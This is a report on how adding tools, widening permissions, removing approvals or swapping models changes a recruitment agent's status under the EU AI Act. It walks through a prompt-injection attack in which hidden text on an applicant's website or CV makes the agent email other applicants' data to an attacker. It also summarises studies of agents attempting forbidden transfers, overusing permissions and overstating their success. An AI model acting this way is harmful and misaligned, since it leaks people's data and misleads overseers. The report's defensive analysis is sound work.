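Ferrario's test for whether a system is still the same depends on both the system's components and the standards it has to meet, such as accuracy and fairness. The baseline should therefore record the components, the standards, and how well the system met those standards at the start.

Ferrario gives the example of a vendor that offers two biometric systems to different airports. They use the same models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and much more expensive. The purchasing authorities consider them the same system because passengers have to queue anyway, while the vendor considers them different. In Ferrario's framework, the answer depends on whether speed was among the standards both systems had to meet. An agent's provider should likewise decide before any dispute which differences matter, for example whether the assessment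 covers the written reasons for a ranking.

Ferrario suggests combining the standards into one overall level that can be tracked over time. But if a recruitment agent's accuracy rose by five points for most applicants and fell by five points for a small group, the overall level could improve and hide a serious problem for that group. The record should therefore keep the separate results too.

A change that leaves the system legally the same can still mislead the people who use it. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine cases in which a new version gives a different output for the same input and expert users cannot tell why. Suppose recruiters have learned that the agent undervalues applicants who change careers, so they always review those applications again. The provider then corrects the fault in an update it had declared in advance. The agent now ranks these applicants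 properly, but recruiters who don't know about the correction may still move them up.

Ferrario and Hatherley attribute the problem to information that does not exist, that users cannot access, or that users do not have time to use. They propose setting thresholds in advance and telling each group of users only about changes large enough to matter for their work, because announcing every update would overload people. A recruiter might receive one sentence about career changers, while an auditor receives the full test results. Under this proposal, a change declared in advance could require a notice to users even if it needs no new assessment.

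### A credit agent that changes itself

Akhtyamov tested a way to let an agent change itself within limits that the provider has declared. It is designed for credit pipelines, where agents check borrowers and draft decisions. The model's weights stay frozen, and the agent may change only the software around the model: the instruction text, the logic for calling tools, and the choice and arrangement of its individual checks. Each change is a visible edit that someone can review and undo.

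The experiment was a simulation that used synthetic data and no language model. A fixed rule with a 2% random error rate stood in for the agent, and the changes came from a random search over a fixed list of possible edits. The experiment therefore tested the control over changes, not a model's ability to come up with good ones.

The simulated agent screened 23,000 alerts about the owners of companies and either flagged or cleared each case. At first it had to flag certain kinds of alert if the owner's direct stake was at least 25%. After 70% of the cases, the supervisor's interpretation changed in one of three ways: the threshold rose, some kinds of alert stopped counting, or the relevant stake became the product of all the stakes along a chain of companies. For example, someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 24% in the second company.

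The old rule now produced too many false alarms. One process tried small edits, such as a different threshold. If these failed three times in a row for the same kind of error, another process tried to replace the whole check with one from a library. Every proposed change had to pass the same admission test on past cases, relabelled according to the new rule. The test calculated the net improvement as

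g = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of cases that the change corrected, c the number it newly got wrong, and n the number of cases in which that kind of error was possible. The change had to meet two conditions:

- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for g was above zero.
- At most 0.5% of all the cases that the agent had previously decided correctly became wrong.

The system logged each decision before any change took effect, in a form that would reveal later tampering.

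One proposal shows why both conditions are necessary. It would have stopped the agent from flagging people on official lists. Among 4,561 harmless cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it failed the test because it also made 864 of 6,696 previously correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, as the agent would have cleared people it should have flagged. The replacement check for chains of companies later passed, because it reduced false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and made only 0.31% of correct decisions wrong.

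The table gives average results for medium-sized rule changes. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of harmless cases that the agent flagged, and the second is the percentage of cases needing a flag that it missed.

| Rule change | No adaptation | Adaptation without the admission test | Adaptation with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
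| Fewer kinds of alert count | 36.9 / 1.8 | 2.0 / 79.7 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Stakes multiplied along the chain | 27.4 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 32.7 | 2.0 / 1.9 |

Without the test, a change only had to reduce the errors visible in recent cases to be adopted. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the agent could appear to improve simply by flagging less. Over 90 runs, it adopted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful, and in 49 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the necessary flags. With the test, the agent adopted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov acknowledges that this last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the separate cases came from the same stream and followed the same rule as those used to decide which changes to adopt.

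Small edits repaired the agent when the threshold or the kinds of alert changed. They could not make it multiply stakes along a chain, and the test rejected all 1,890 attempts when only small edits were available. Under the largest version of this rule change, the full system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. It rejected the correct repair 24 times because random errors pushed newly wrong decisions above the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% let it recover in all 10 runs.

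The test also depended on up-to-date labels. When the past cases still had labels from the old interpretation, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct. A person therefore has to write the new rule before the agent can adapt to it.

This dependence on a new rule complicates Akhtyamov's argument that the design makes changes "pre-determinable" under Article 43(4). Before supply, the provider can describe the possible edits, the library and the admission test, but not a supervisor's future interpretation. An authority could accept that the declared procedure covers whatever repair follows, or treat the new rule for flagging people as the real change, which nobody had assessed. The second view becomes stronger the more the new rule changes who gets flagged.

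The method would also need additions before it suited recruitment. The simulation had no data on protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, so it did not measure bias. Recruiters, like the analysts, mostly see the cases that the agent puts forward, so they miss most of its mistakes among low-ranked applicants. A test for a declared change should therefore include suitable applicants whom the agent might wrongly rank low.

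Akhtyamov also reports a separate benchmark run with 3,582 cases in which a necessary data source had not responded. The correct action was to pass the case to a person. A simulated pipeline that ignored missing responses decided 55.1% of these cases anyway. Adding a simulated layer for checking and recovery reduced this to 6.5%. So an agent's baseline should include what it does when a tool fails.

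### What EN 18286 asks for

Clause 9.4 of EN 18286:2026, the European standard on quality management for providers under the AI Act, deals with modifications. The corresponding provisions are in clause 9.3 of the public consultation draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The final wording may differ, but the draft shows the approach.

Under the draft, the provider must control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. If necessary, it must act on harm to the system's quality, gaps in monitoring, and any risk that it had not documented and accepted at the previous conformity assessment. Each version must be identifiable and traceable to its documentation and to the businesses that received it. If the software company supplies different chains with versions of its agent that have different tools, it needs to know which chain has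 which version.

For pre-declared changes, the draft suggests documentation similar to an FDA change plan, including expected performance, test methods, numerical limits and an impact assessment. It also suggests covering how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, which suits agents well. But the draft says the documentation "can" include these things, and in a standard "can" expresses a possibility, not a requirement. This part can also apply to continuous learning "and other situations", so a provider could use it for planned tools. However, a standard cannot widen the exemption in Article 43(4), and the legal basis for those tools remains the definition of substantial modification.

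The European Commission has since cited the final standard in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Those requirements include having procedures for managing modifications.

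The presumption does not cover the agent's accuracy, robustness or human oversight, which other standards are to address. It also does not establish that the provider classified a particular change correctly. The software company could follow its procedure perfectly and still be wrong to conclude that a new email tool is a minor change. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as supporting organisations in meeting regulatory requirements, which falls short of deciding individual cases for them.

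### A narrow and a broad declaration

The recruitment agent's provider could declare calendar access before the first supply as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Tool | A calendar service that supplies only free and busy times |
| Permission | Read access to the calendars of recruiters assigned to the vacancy, without titles, guests or notes |
| Use | Suggesting interview times to recruiters |
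| Excluded use | Ranking applicants; the software withholds calendar data until the ranking is final |
| Test | Rank the 400 test applications 20 times with the tool and 20 times without it |
| Limit | The average shortlist rate of any group changes by no more than one percentage point from the baseline |
| If the test fails | The provider does not release the tool under this declaration |
| Notice | Recruiters learn what the agent can see before the tool becomes active |

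This declaration covers only change 1 of the seven, read access to calendars. It does not name a brand, so the provider can switch to another calendar service that supplies the same data. A declaration limited to version 4.2 of one product would be too narrow, because even a routine update would fall outside it.

The provider might prefer something more flexible:

> The agent may use any business application that the customer connects, with the permissions needed to support personnel decisions. The provider may update its components. It will test all changes appropriately.

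All seven changes fit this text. The calendar, web search and email account are business applications, the model is a component, sending rejections without approval is a permission that supports personnel decisions, and promotion is a personnel decision. If such a declaration were valid, the provider could turn a program that ranks applicants for shop jobs into one that rejects people and selects managers without ever making a substantial modification.

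The broad declaration should not work, because nobody can show in an initial assessment that an agent will stay accurate and secure when it is given an unnamed application with unspecified permissions. The declaration is also much less detailed than the description point 2(f) requires. The provider has also widened the intended purpose by including all personnel decisions, and would have to demonstrate compliance for promotions and dismissals from the start.

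A declaration may go unchecked. Under internal control, the provider writes and approves its own declaration, and an authority may see it only after something has gone wrong. A broad declaration that nobody challenges would let its provider skip all later assessments, and careful providers would then bear costs that their competitors avoid.

An authority could judge a declaration by whether an outsider, given only the declaration and a proposed change, could tell if the change is covered and which test it must pass. The calendar declaration meets this standard, unlike the broad one. A provider could also declare a whole category of tools, such as "read-only sources of shop opening hours", because every tool in it supplies the same kind of data and can be tested the same way. "Read-only sources" would be too wide, since it includes both opening hours and applicants' social media accounts.

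### Agents that never had a baseline

A general office agent usually has no declaration and no assessed version to compare later ones with, because its provider never had to carry out a conformity assessment.

In one of CERRE's examples, university teaching staff use a general assistant to write exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade students' answers against those solutions by hand. Evaluating learning outcomes can be a high-risk use. It is unclear whether preparing material for that evaluation is close enough to it to count as high-risk too, and there is no original assessment to show what the assistant was for. If it did count, many universities would become providers of high-risk systems through ordinary office work.

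If an organisation clearly gives a general agent a high-risk purpose, it has to create a baseline for the first conformity assessment. For example, an employer that turns its office assistant into a recruitment tool would record the assistant's model, tools and permissions at that point. The assistant's vendor may keep adding connections every month for all its customers. The vendor considers these routine updates, but each one changes the system the employer assessed. The employer would need a fixed version, or at least a way to block new connections until it has tested them.

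Agents outside the high-risk class may never get a safety baseline. Nannini and colleagues find that the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which applies to consumer products, probably does not cover stand-alone software. The Cyber Resilience Act can require an assessment of an installed agent, but that assessment covers attacks, not the harm an agent may do in normal operation.

A company can still keep a record voluntarily. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that organisations could adopt the Act's approach to changes for any AI system, even when the law does not require it. For an office agent, the record could start with a list of its tools, permissions and excluded uses. If someone then connected the applicant database, the company could ask whether the agent was becoming a recruitment system before anyone used it to rank people.

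## Adding tools and widening permissions

A provider with a recorded baseline can tell which tool or permission is new, but it still has to judge whether the change affects compliance with the AI Act's requirements. That depends on what the new tool does and on what the agent could already read and do.

### How a connection changes the risk

A new tool or permission can raise an agent's risks in several ways, which touch different requirements of the Act:

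| What the change adds | Example in the recruitment agent | Requirement it touches |
|---|---|---|
| New data comes in | Search results about an applicant | Data (Article 10), accuracy (Article 15) |
| New actions go out | Booking an interview | Risk management (Article 9), logging (Article 12) |
| Some actions are hard to reverse | Sending a rejection | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Strangers can write text that the agent reads | Hidden instructions on an applicant's website | Cybersecurity (Article 15) |
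| Tools work together | The database's contents leave by email | Risk management (Article 9), cybersecurity (Article 15) |

Data from a new tool matters even though nobody retrains the model. Article 10 sets quality rules for the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. Adding a search tool doesn't change those data sets, but they may no longer represent what the agent reads. The provider measured the recruitment agent's accuracy on 400 test applications, and those figures cover only rankings based on a CV alone. With web search, the agent may rank one applicant on the CV alone, another on a CV and a professional website, and a third on a CV and a news story about a namesake.

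New actions can affect people who never use the agent. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and manage foreseeable risks, and giving calendar access to an agent that previously only wrote a list adds the risk that it will cancel someone's interview. The law firm Bristows recommends an inventory of every external action the agent can perform and everyone those actions can affect, including people who receive its emails. Logs must also cover the new actions, because a record of the ranking won't show why an interview disappeared from a calendar. Bristows suggests also recording why the agent chose one tool over another, but warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

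A recruiter can correct a ranking before anyone acts on it, and can usually restore a deleted calendar entry, but cannot take back a sent email. Nannini and colleagues conclude from Article 14 that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough if they cannot be undone and this leaves an unacceptable risk. A person must then be able to intervene in time, for example through a confirmation prompt.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in a web page, email or document, and the model follows it as if it were part of the task. Narrow permissions limit the damage but do not stop the model from reading the instruction. According to a survey of attacks that Nannini and colleagues cite, current defences do not prevent an attack from spreading from one tool to another, or an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds.

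Wider permissions can also expose information to employees who shouldn't see it. If the agent can read every shop's applications, a manager who is allowed to see only one shop's could ask the agent about the others. The software therefore has to check the rights of the person asking as well as those of the agent.

### Private records, web text and outgoing email

Suppose the recruitment agent can read the applicant database, open web pages and send email without approval. Each ability has an ordinary use. An attacker could combine them as follows:

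1. The attacker applies for a job with a plausible CV that links to a personal website.
2. The website contains a sentence in white letters on a white background. It asks the reader to complete the background check by emailing all applicants' names and phone numbers to a certain address.
3. The agent opens the page to learn about the candidate, and the software adds the page's text to the model's next input.
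4. The model treats the sentence as part of its task and requests the data. The software allows this because the agent may read the database.
5. The model requests an email to the attacker's address, and the software allows that too.

Every tool worked as intended, and the agent stayed within its permissions. The attack needs all three abilities. Without the database there is nothing to steal, without the website the attacker cannot give the instruction, and without email the data stays inside the company.

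Real tools do not always divide so neatly. The recruitment agent reads untrusted material even at its baseline, because CVs contain text from strangers. A tool that can open any web address can also send data out without another tool, because the agent can put a phone number in the address it requests. A provider should therefore check what a tool can do rather than rely on its name.

Nannini and colleagues trace the idea behind this example to the programmer Simon Willison, who called the combination of untrusted input, private data and external communication a "lethal trifecta". In October 2025, Meta replaced external communication with any action that changes something. The Spanish data protection authority adopted a similar "rule of 2" in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action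 affecting individuals. A change that breaks the rule gives the provider a concrete risk to examine under Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, but it is not automatically a substantial modification, because the rule is guidance on data protection law.

A provider that checks tools one at a time will not find such combinations. A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 tools make 10 pairs and 10 tools make 45. An eleventh tool adds 10 more. Even testing every pair would miss the theft above, because the theft requires three abilities. Ten tools make 120 sets of three.

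To reduce the work, the provider can record whether each tool reads private data, reads text from outsiders or acts on the outside world, then check whether adding a new tool gives the agent all three abilities. However, this check finds only one known pattern of risk. An address lookup and a travel-time service could together lead an agent to rank applicants from poorer districts lower, and the check could miss this because it involves no attacker or outgoing message.

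### Removing an approval step

When the recruitment agent starts sending rejections without approval (change 5), it uses the email account it already has and gets no new tool. Suppose it drafts 1,000 rejections, of which 30 are mistakes, and recruiters catch 24 of these before they go out. Removing the approval step raises the number of people wrongly rejected from six to 30, even though the agent makes the same number of mistakes. Giving the agent a new tool, such as read access to a calendar, might not change the outcome for any applicant.

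The approval step also protects the company's data. A recruiter who reads each email would probably notice one that sends a list of phone numbers to a stranger. Without that step, only software can block the email.

CERRE proposes that official guidance treat changes in human oversight the same way as technical changes. Its proposed list of changes that may affect compliance includes new oversight arrangements and reconfigured safeguards, alongside new tools, data sources and models. A provider that checked only for new code or connections would miss a change in oversight.

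How much an approval step achieves depends on the people who carry it out. Bristows warns that busy teams approve requests without checking them properly if they have to approve every step. If the recruiters above caught only three of the 30 mistakes, removing approval would raise the number of wrong rejections from 27 to 30. The provider could then argue that the change hardly matters. But in that case the agent probably never had the effective oversight that Article 14 requires, which is a worse problem for the provider than a new assessment.

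An approval step can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, for example if an engineer moves it from the software into the agent's written instructions. Recruiters may hardly notice, because the agent will still stop for approval most of the time, but the provider should treat the change as the removal of a safeguard.

An agent doesn't have to stop all its work while one action awaits approval. Nannini and colleagues recommend that the software trace which actions depend on each other and hold back only those that depend on the pending action. The recruitment agent could leave one rejection waiting and continue with another vacancy. Delay is therefore a weaker reason for removing approvals.

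### Tools that users connect or the agent finds

Many agents have a menu where users can connect other services. If users can connect any service, the provider is letting them change the agent in ways it has not assessed.

If a recruiter connects such a service and the change is substantial, the recruiter's employer can become the provider. The software company would say its customer made the change. An authority might reply that the company designed a high-risk agent to accept unlimited tools and could not have shown that the agent would stay compliant. Both can be right, since the customer's new duties do not correct a poor initial assessment. The safest design for a high-risk agent blocks any connection the provider has not tested.

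Some agents look for tools themselves. If the recruitment agent cannot open a file, it might search a public directory, read the descriptions of several converters and connect to one. Unlike a tested catalogue, a directory that strangers can add to may contain tools that did not exist when the provider carried out its assessment.

Finding tools at run time causes several further problems:

- The model reads a tool's description before it calls the tool, so a hostile description can influence the agent even if the agent never uses that tool.
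- The tool's owner can later change what the tool does without anyone touching the agent.
- An agent that connects a commercial service within seconds leaves its provider without the written supplier agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

The provider can avoid most of this by letting the agent propose tools and having a person decide whether to add them. For example, the agent could report that it needs a file converter, and an engineer would test one and add it to the catalogue. The engineer would still have to check whether adding it is a substantial modification, but at least somebody would know that the agent had changed.

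### Experiments with and without tools

Tools may also affect a model's behaviour on tasks that do not need them. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that work with images and text. They gave the models harmful requests, such as asking how to pick the pocket of a person in a photograph. Each model answered once without tools and once with access to four: zooming, image tagging, text recognition and a code interpreter.

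Every model refused less often with tools on all three sets of test questions. On average, the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 20.8% to 25.5%. Failures to refuse also became more common as a model made more tool calls.

The information from the tools does not seem to be the main cause. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate was almost the same (34.0% and 34.2%). They suspect that tool results bury the original request, and repeating the request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%. This is a reason to test whether a calendar tool changes the recruitment agent's ranking, even if nothing in the calendar is relevant. The effect there may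 be quite different in size, since the tools in the study only analysed images and the requests were harmful from the start.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared models' text responses with their actions in a simulated bank. The bank's rules forbade transfers over $1,000 and splitting a larger payment into several smaller ones. The study tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on five types of request in three settings: without a payment tool, with a tool that allowed forbidden transfers, and with a tool that blocked them. It ran each combination of model, request type and setting 50 times, for a total of 1,500 runs.

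With the tool, Llama 3.1 made or attempted forbidden transfers in response to 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral 7B did so for 0% and 76%. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never suggested breaking the rules, while Mistral 7B did in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. A model without a payment tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the comparison exaggerates the tool's effect. The comparison is still good evidence that a provider cannot judge an agent's actions from its answers as a chatbot.

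In the setting that blocked transfers, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when requests involved calculations, and the software stopped it. A bank that counted only completed transfers would have missed these attempts. An approval step can hide an agent's errors in the same way, so before the recruitment agent's provider removes the approval step for rejections, it should count how many drafts recruiters have stopped or corrected.

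### Experiments with narrower and wider permissions

In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents read more personal data than a request requires. They wrote 720 requests in eight areas, including personnel systems, banking and healthcare, and ran each one three times on seven models. Each area had six tools, and annotators had marked the smallest set each request needed.

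The models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They called almost no unnecessary tools when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times the necessary number when requests were vague. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept the requests the same and varied the number of available tools from 4 to 48. Excess calls increased as the number of available tools rose to 24, then levelled off.

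An exact list of permitted tools in the agent's instructions almost eliminated the excess, bringing the ratio down to 0.96. The models still called 95% of the tools they needed. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the lists, the models used more tools, roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools allowed. So the provider of a recruitment agent should expect it to use a wider permission, even for tasks it could already do without one.

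These results have two limits. The benchmark checks whether an agent called the right tools, not whether it completed the task. It also counts every call beyond the user's literal request as excess, but when people judged 340 of these calls, they considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted.

Other researchers have found that models tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that each came with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and a tool of either kind could do the job. According to the summary in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models often picked the higher-privilege tools anyway, and did so more after a temporary failure. In *FORTIS* (2026), models took a request about several items as a reason to use a tool with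 access to everything, even though the experiments involved no attacker. For example, an agent with both narrow and full access to a recruiter's calendar might clear all of it when it only had to cancel three interviews.

Narrower limits need not make an agent less useful. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), researchers gave three coding agents 128 tasks each, first with the original request and then with an added statement of what the agent was allowed to change:

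| Coding agent | Correct final result, without and with the statement | Tasks with changes outside the scope, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25% / 94% | 13 / 0 |
| Codex | 34% / 99% | 54 / 0 |
| Qwen Code | 21% / 49% | 24 / 0 |

Part of the gain probably came from clearer instructions, since the original requests left the agents to infer the scope. An automatic permission check wrongly blocked about 6%, 1% and 0% of actions, respectively. Because the agents no longer tried anything outside the scope, the experiment could not measure how often the check would miss a violation. Qwen Code also left many tasks unfinished after the system denied its attempts to write to memory files.

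### Experiments with planted instructions

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as email and payments. They then added up to four difficulties to the same tasks:

- a record contained a planted instruction;
- someone other than the user asked for a change;
- a text suggested changing something in an app that the task did not require;
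- an action returned an error that did not reveal whether it had worked.

When tasks included every difficulty that fitted them, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The strongest models' success rates fell the most, with Claude Fable 5.1 dropping from 96.6% to 56.0%. Requests from people other than the user caused more failures than planted instructions, and on their own caused the agents to fail 42.2% of the tasks. For a recruitment agent, an applicant's message saying "your manager has agreed to move me to the next round" may therefore be a greater problem than instructions hidden in white text.

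Agents also overstated their success more often, in 61.4% of runs compared with 27.4%. This supports keeping an independent log under Article 12, because a provider cannot reconstruct what happened from the agent's own account.

Whether an agent follows a hostile instruction can also depend on where the instruction appears in a series of tool results. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini followed a planted instruction in 60% of runs when it arrived with the first tool result, 20% with the second, 10% with the third, and none with the fourth or fifth. With only 20 runs for each position, the exact figures are uncertain.

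Neither experiment tested the same agent with narrower and then wider permissions while an attacker tried to misuse them. The experiments show that planted text can redirect an agent, but not how many successful attacks a provider would prevent by limiting the email tool to applicants' addresses. There is also a gap in research on actions outside the system. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) studied a tool that fetches web pages and left the direct risks of messaging, payment and code-execution tools to future work. The recruitment agent's provider will therefore have to run its own tests.

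### Changes 1 to 6 under the AI Act

The answers below assume that nobody declared the changes at the initial assessment. They follow CERRE's reading, which depends on whether the system's risks change. All six changes could count as substantial modifications under the looser "may affect" wording of Recital 128.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads recruiters' calendars | Probably not | Whether calendar data can influence the ranking |
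| 2. Books, moves and cancels appointments | Probably | Whether the agent can act without a recruiter's choice |
| 3. Searches the web for candidates | Very likely | Whether search results can influence the ranking |
| 4. Sends emails after approval | Probably not | Whether recruiters catch mistakes before they approve |
| 5. Sends rejections without approval | Very likely | Whether a recruiter has already decided on each rejection |
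| 6. Ranks staff for promotion | Yes | Which purpose the provider assessed |

**Change 1.** Knowing when recruiters are free should not alter who ranks highest, and finding a time for an interview is a minor addition to the agent's purpose. The best argument for calling this a substantial modification is that the model reads everything as one input. A calendar entry such as "call with Anna, seemed unreliable" could lower Anna's ranking, and invitations from outsiders could carry hostile instructions. The provider can settle this by running the test from the narrow calendar declaration. If the software also enforces that declaration's limits on what the agent sees and when, little of the objection remains.

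**Change 2.** As described, the permission lets the agent cancel any interview, so an applicant may miss out on a job. The provider designed its human oversight for an agent that could only write a list. The provider could point out in its defence that the Commission treats a stand-alone scheduling tool as exempt, and that a recruiter can restore a cancelled appointment. This is a good argument if the agent only books applicants whom a recruiter has chosen and needs confirmation to cancel. It fails if the agent can decide by itself who gets an interview, because choosing whom to invite was the recruiters' job.

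**Change 3.** The agent now judges applicants on material that they did not submit and the provider did not test. It may find a person's age, religion or pregnancy, or confuse two people with the same name. This affects accuracy and the relevance of the test data, and hostile websites create a new security risk. Applicants choose what to put in a CV, and the agent's search can go far beyond it. This difference matters even though the provider could argue that the agent already deals with unreliable text, since CVs are also incomplete and written by strangers. The answer would change only if the search results could not affect the ranking, as with a different tool that only looked up a shop's opening hours.

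**Change 4.** A recruiter still has to approve every message, so the agent cannot contact anyone alone. But applicant data could now leave the company by email, and approval protects against this only if recruiters read what they approve. A recruiter who has to approve 300 messages a day may well stop reading them. The provider could test this by placing 20 faulty drafts among 400 normal ones, some with a wrong decision and some with another applicant's data. If recruiters stop nearly all of the faulty drafts, the existing oversight probably still works. If they let half through, the email tool has changed the risk and the provider should do a new assessment.

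**Change 5.** The agent can now reject applicants without a person checking the message, and someone rejected by mistake may never find out. This affects human oversight even if the ranking is as accurate as before. The agent's purpose may also change from ranking applicants to rejecting them. The change also gives the agent the dangerous combination from the earlier example, even without web search. An attacker can apply for a job and write in the CV that the reply should include the other applicants' phone numbers. The agent then reads the numbers from the database and sends them in an ordinary rejection.

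The opposite answer is plausible if a recruiter has already rejected each person and the agent only delivers the decision. The software could allow rejections only for people on the recruiter's list and use a fixed text in which only the applicant's name changes. Sending the email would then be a clerical step. This argument is unlikely to succeed if the agent decides who falls below the cutoff.

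**Change 6.** The provider assessed the agent for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and promoting current employees is a different purpose. The Act lists recruitment and promotion as separate uses within the area of employment. CERRE would presume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial, even without the untested performance records.

With the narrow purpose in this example, the agent needs a new assessment before anyone uses it for promotions. If the chain's administrator connects the staff records without involving the software company, the chain is responsible for that assessment. The provider's best argument against a new assessment is that both uses belong to the same area and involve comparing people for a job. That argument would be worth making if the assessed purpose were "comparing candidates for retail positions, including current staff". The instructions,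 sales material and technical documentation will show whether it was.

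## Replacing the underlying model

Change 7 leaves the recruitment agent's tools and permissions as they were. But the model chooses every tool call and writes all the output, so replacing it can change all of the agent's behaviour at once, including how much weight the agent gives to a gap in a CV and whether it obeys an instruction hidden in the CV. The provider can work out which requirements a new tool affects from what the tool does, but has to test a new model to find out what has changed.

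Replacing the model can change how often an agent uses its tools, even if the tools stay the same. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) covers 7,040 tasks and 20 models. On average, GPT-5.4 looked up records of earlier work 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times, although both called the tools for the current task about equally often. A permission to read old records that one model rarely uses could therefore be used several times per task after the model is replaced.

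### Four ways a model can change

A provider that chooses to swap models for better results or lower costs can pick the date, run both models side by side and call off the swap if the tests go badly. If it moves customers over gradually, two of them may rank the same CV differently for a while. Ferrario and Hatherley note that copies of one system can diverge in this way when their update schedules differ.

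Sometimes the provider has to replace the model. Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that suppliers of commercial models retire old versions on published schedules, and customers must move to a successor or lose access. Article 3(23) of the AI Act has no exception for forced changes. If the successor makes a new assessment necessary and the provider hasn't finished it by the retirement date, the provider has to take the agent out of service. The provider should therefore start testing the successor as soon as the supplier announces the date.

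A supplier can also alter a model without changing its name. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a supplier's release is not a change event inside the company that uses the model, so ordinary change control would not catch it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a possible case, in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. The trial was small and manual, and normal variation between runs could also explain the result.

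A silent update to the model still changes the agent, because the model is part of it. Choosing a model name such as "latest" may show that the provider expected updates, but not that it assessed a particular one. It is safer to fix the exact version and use the written agreement under Article 25(4) to require the supplier to announce changes. A provider that runs an open model on its own servers avoids silent updates and forced retirement, but has to maintain the model itself.

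In fine-tuning, a company trains an existing model further on its own examples, such as past rankings that recruiters approved. This changes the model's internal values, and the company decides what the model learns from. CERRE lists fine-tuning on different data among the changes that may affect compliance, along with further training on human feedback and "unlearning", which removes something a model has learned.

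### Better averages, worse answers

Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions. They asked each model every question 50 times, with the same settings. They counted a question as better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and applied the same method, they found almost no false changes.

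| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions that got better | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
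| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, scores fell on some questions, even where the average rose. In the last row, the drop of 3.9 points shrank to 0.04 when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the answers might not have noticed these differences, but an agent's software has to process the model's output, and a misplaced heading or bracket can make a tool call fail.

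Grading documents is closer to ranking applicants. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models grade from 0 to 3 how well a text passage answers a search query. They kept the instructions the same and compared the models' grades with human assessors' grades. With one set of instructions, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on one data set and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another.

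The paper reports that the newer model misgraded 28.0% of the passages that the older one had graded correctly, but agreement fell too far for that to be possible. The figure fits if it is a share of all passages, which would mean the newer model misgraded nearly half of the passages the older one got right. The same figure was only 2.3% for the switch from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, so a small step between versions can be nearly harmless.

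The result also depended on the instructions. When the models had to answer a fixed list of questions about each passage, the same switch to GPT-5 Mini raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first data set. The recruitment agent's provider can therefore learn little from a supplier's published scores about how a new model will work with the agent's own instructions.

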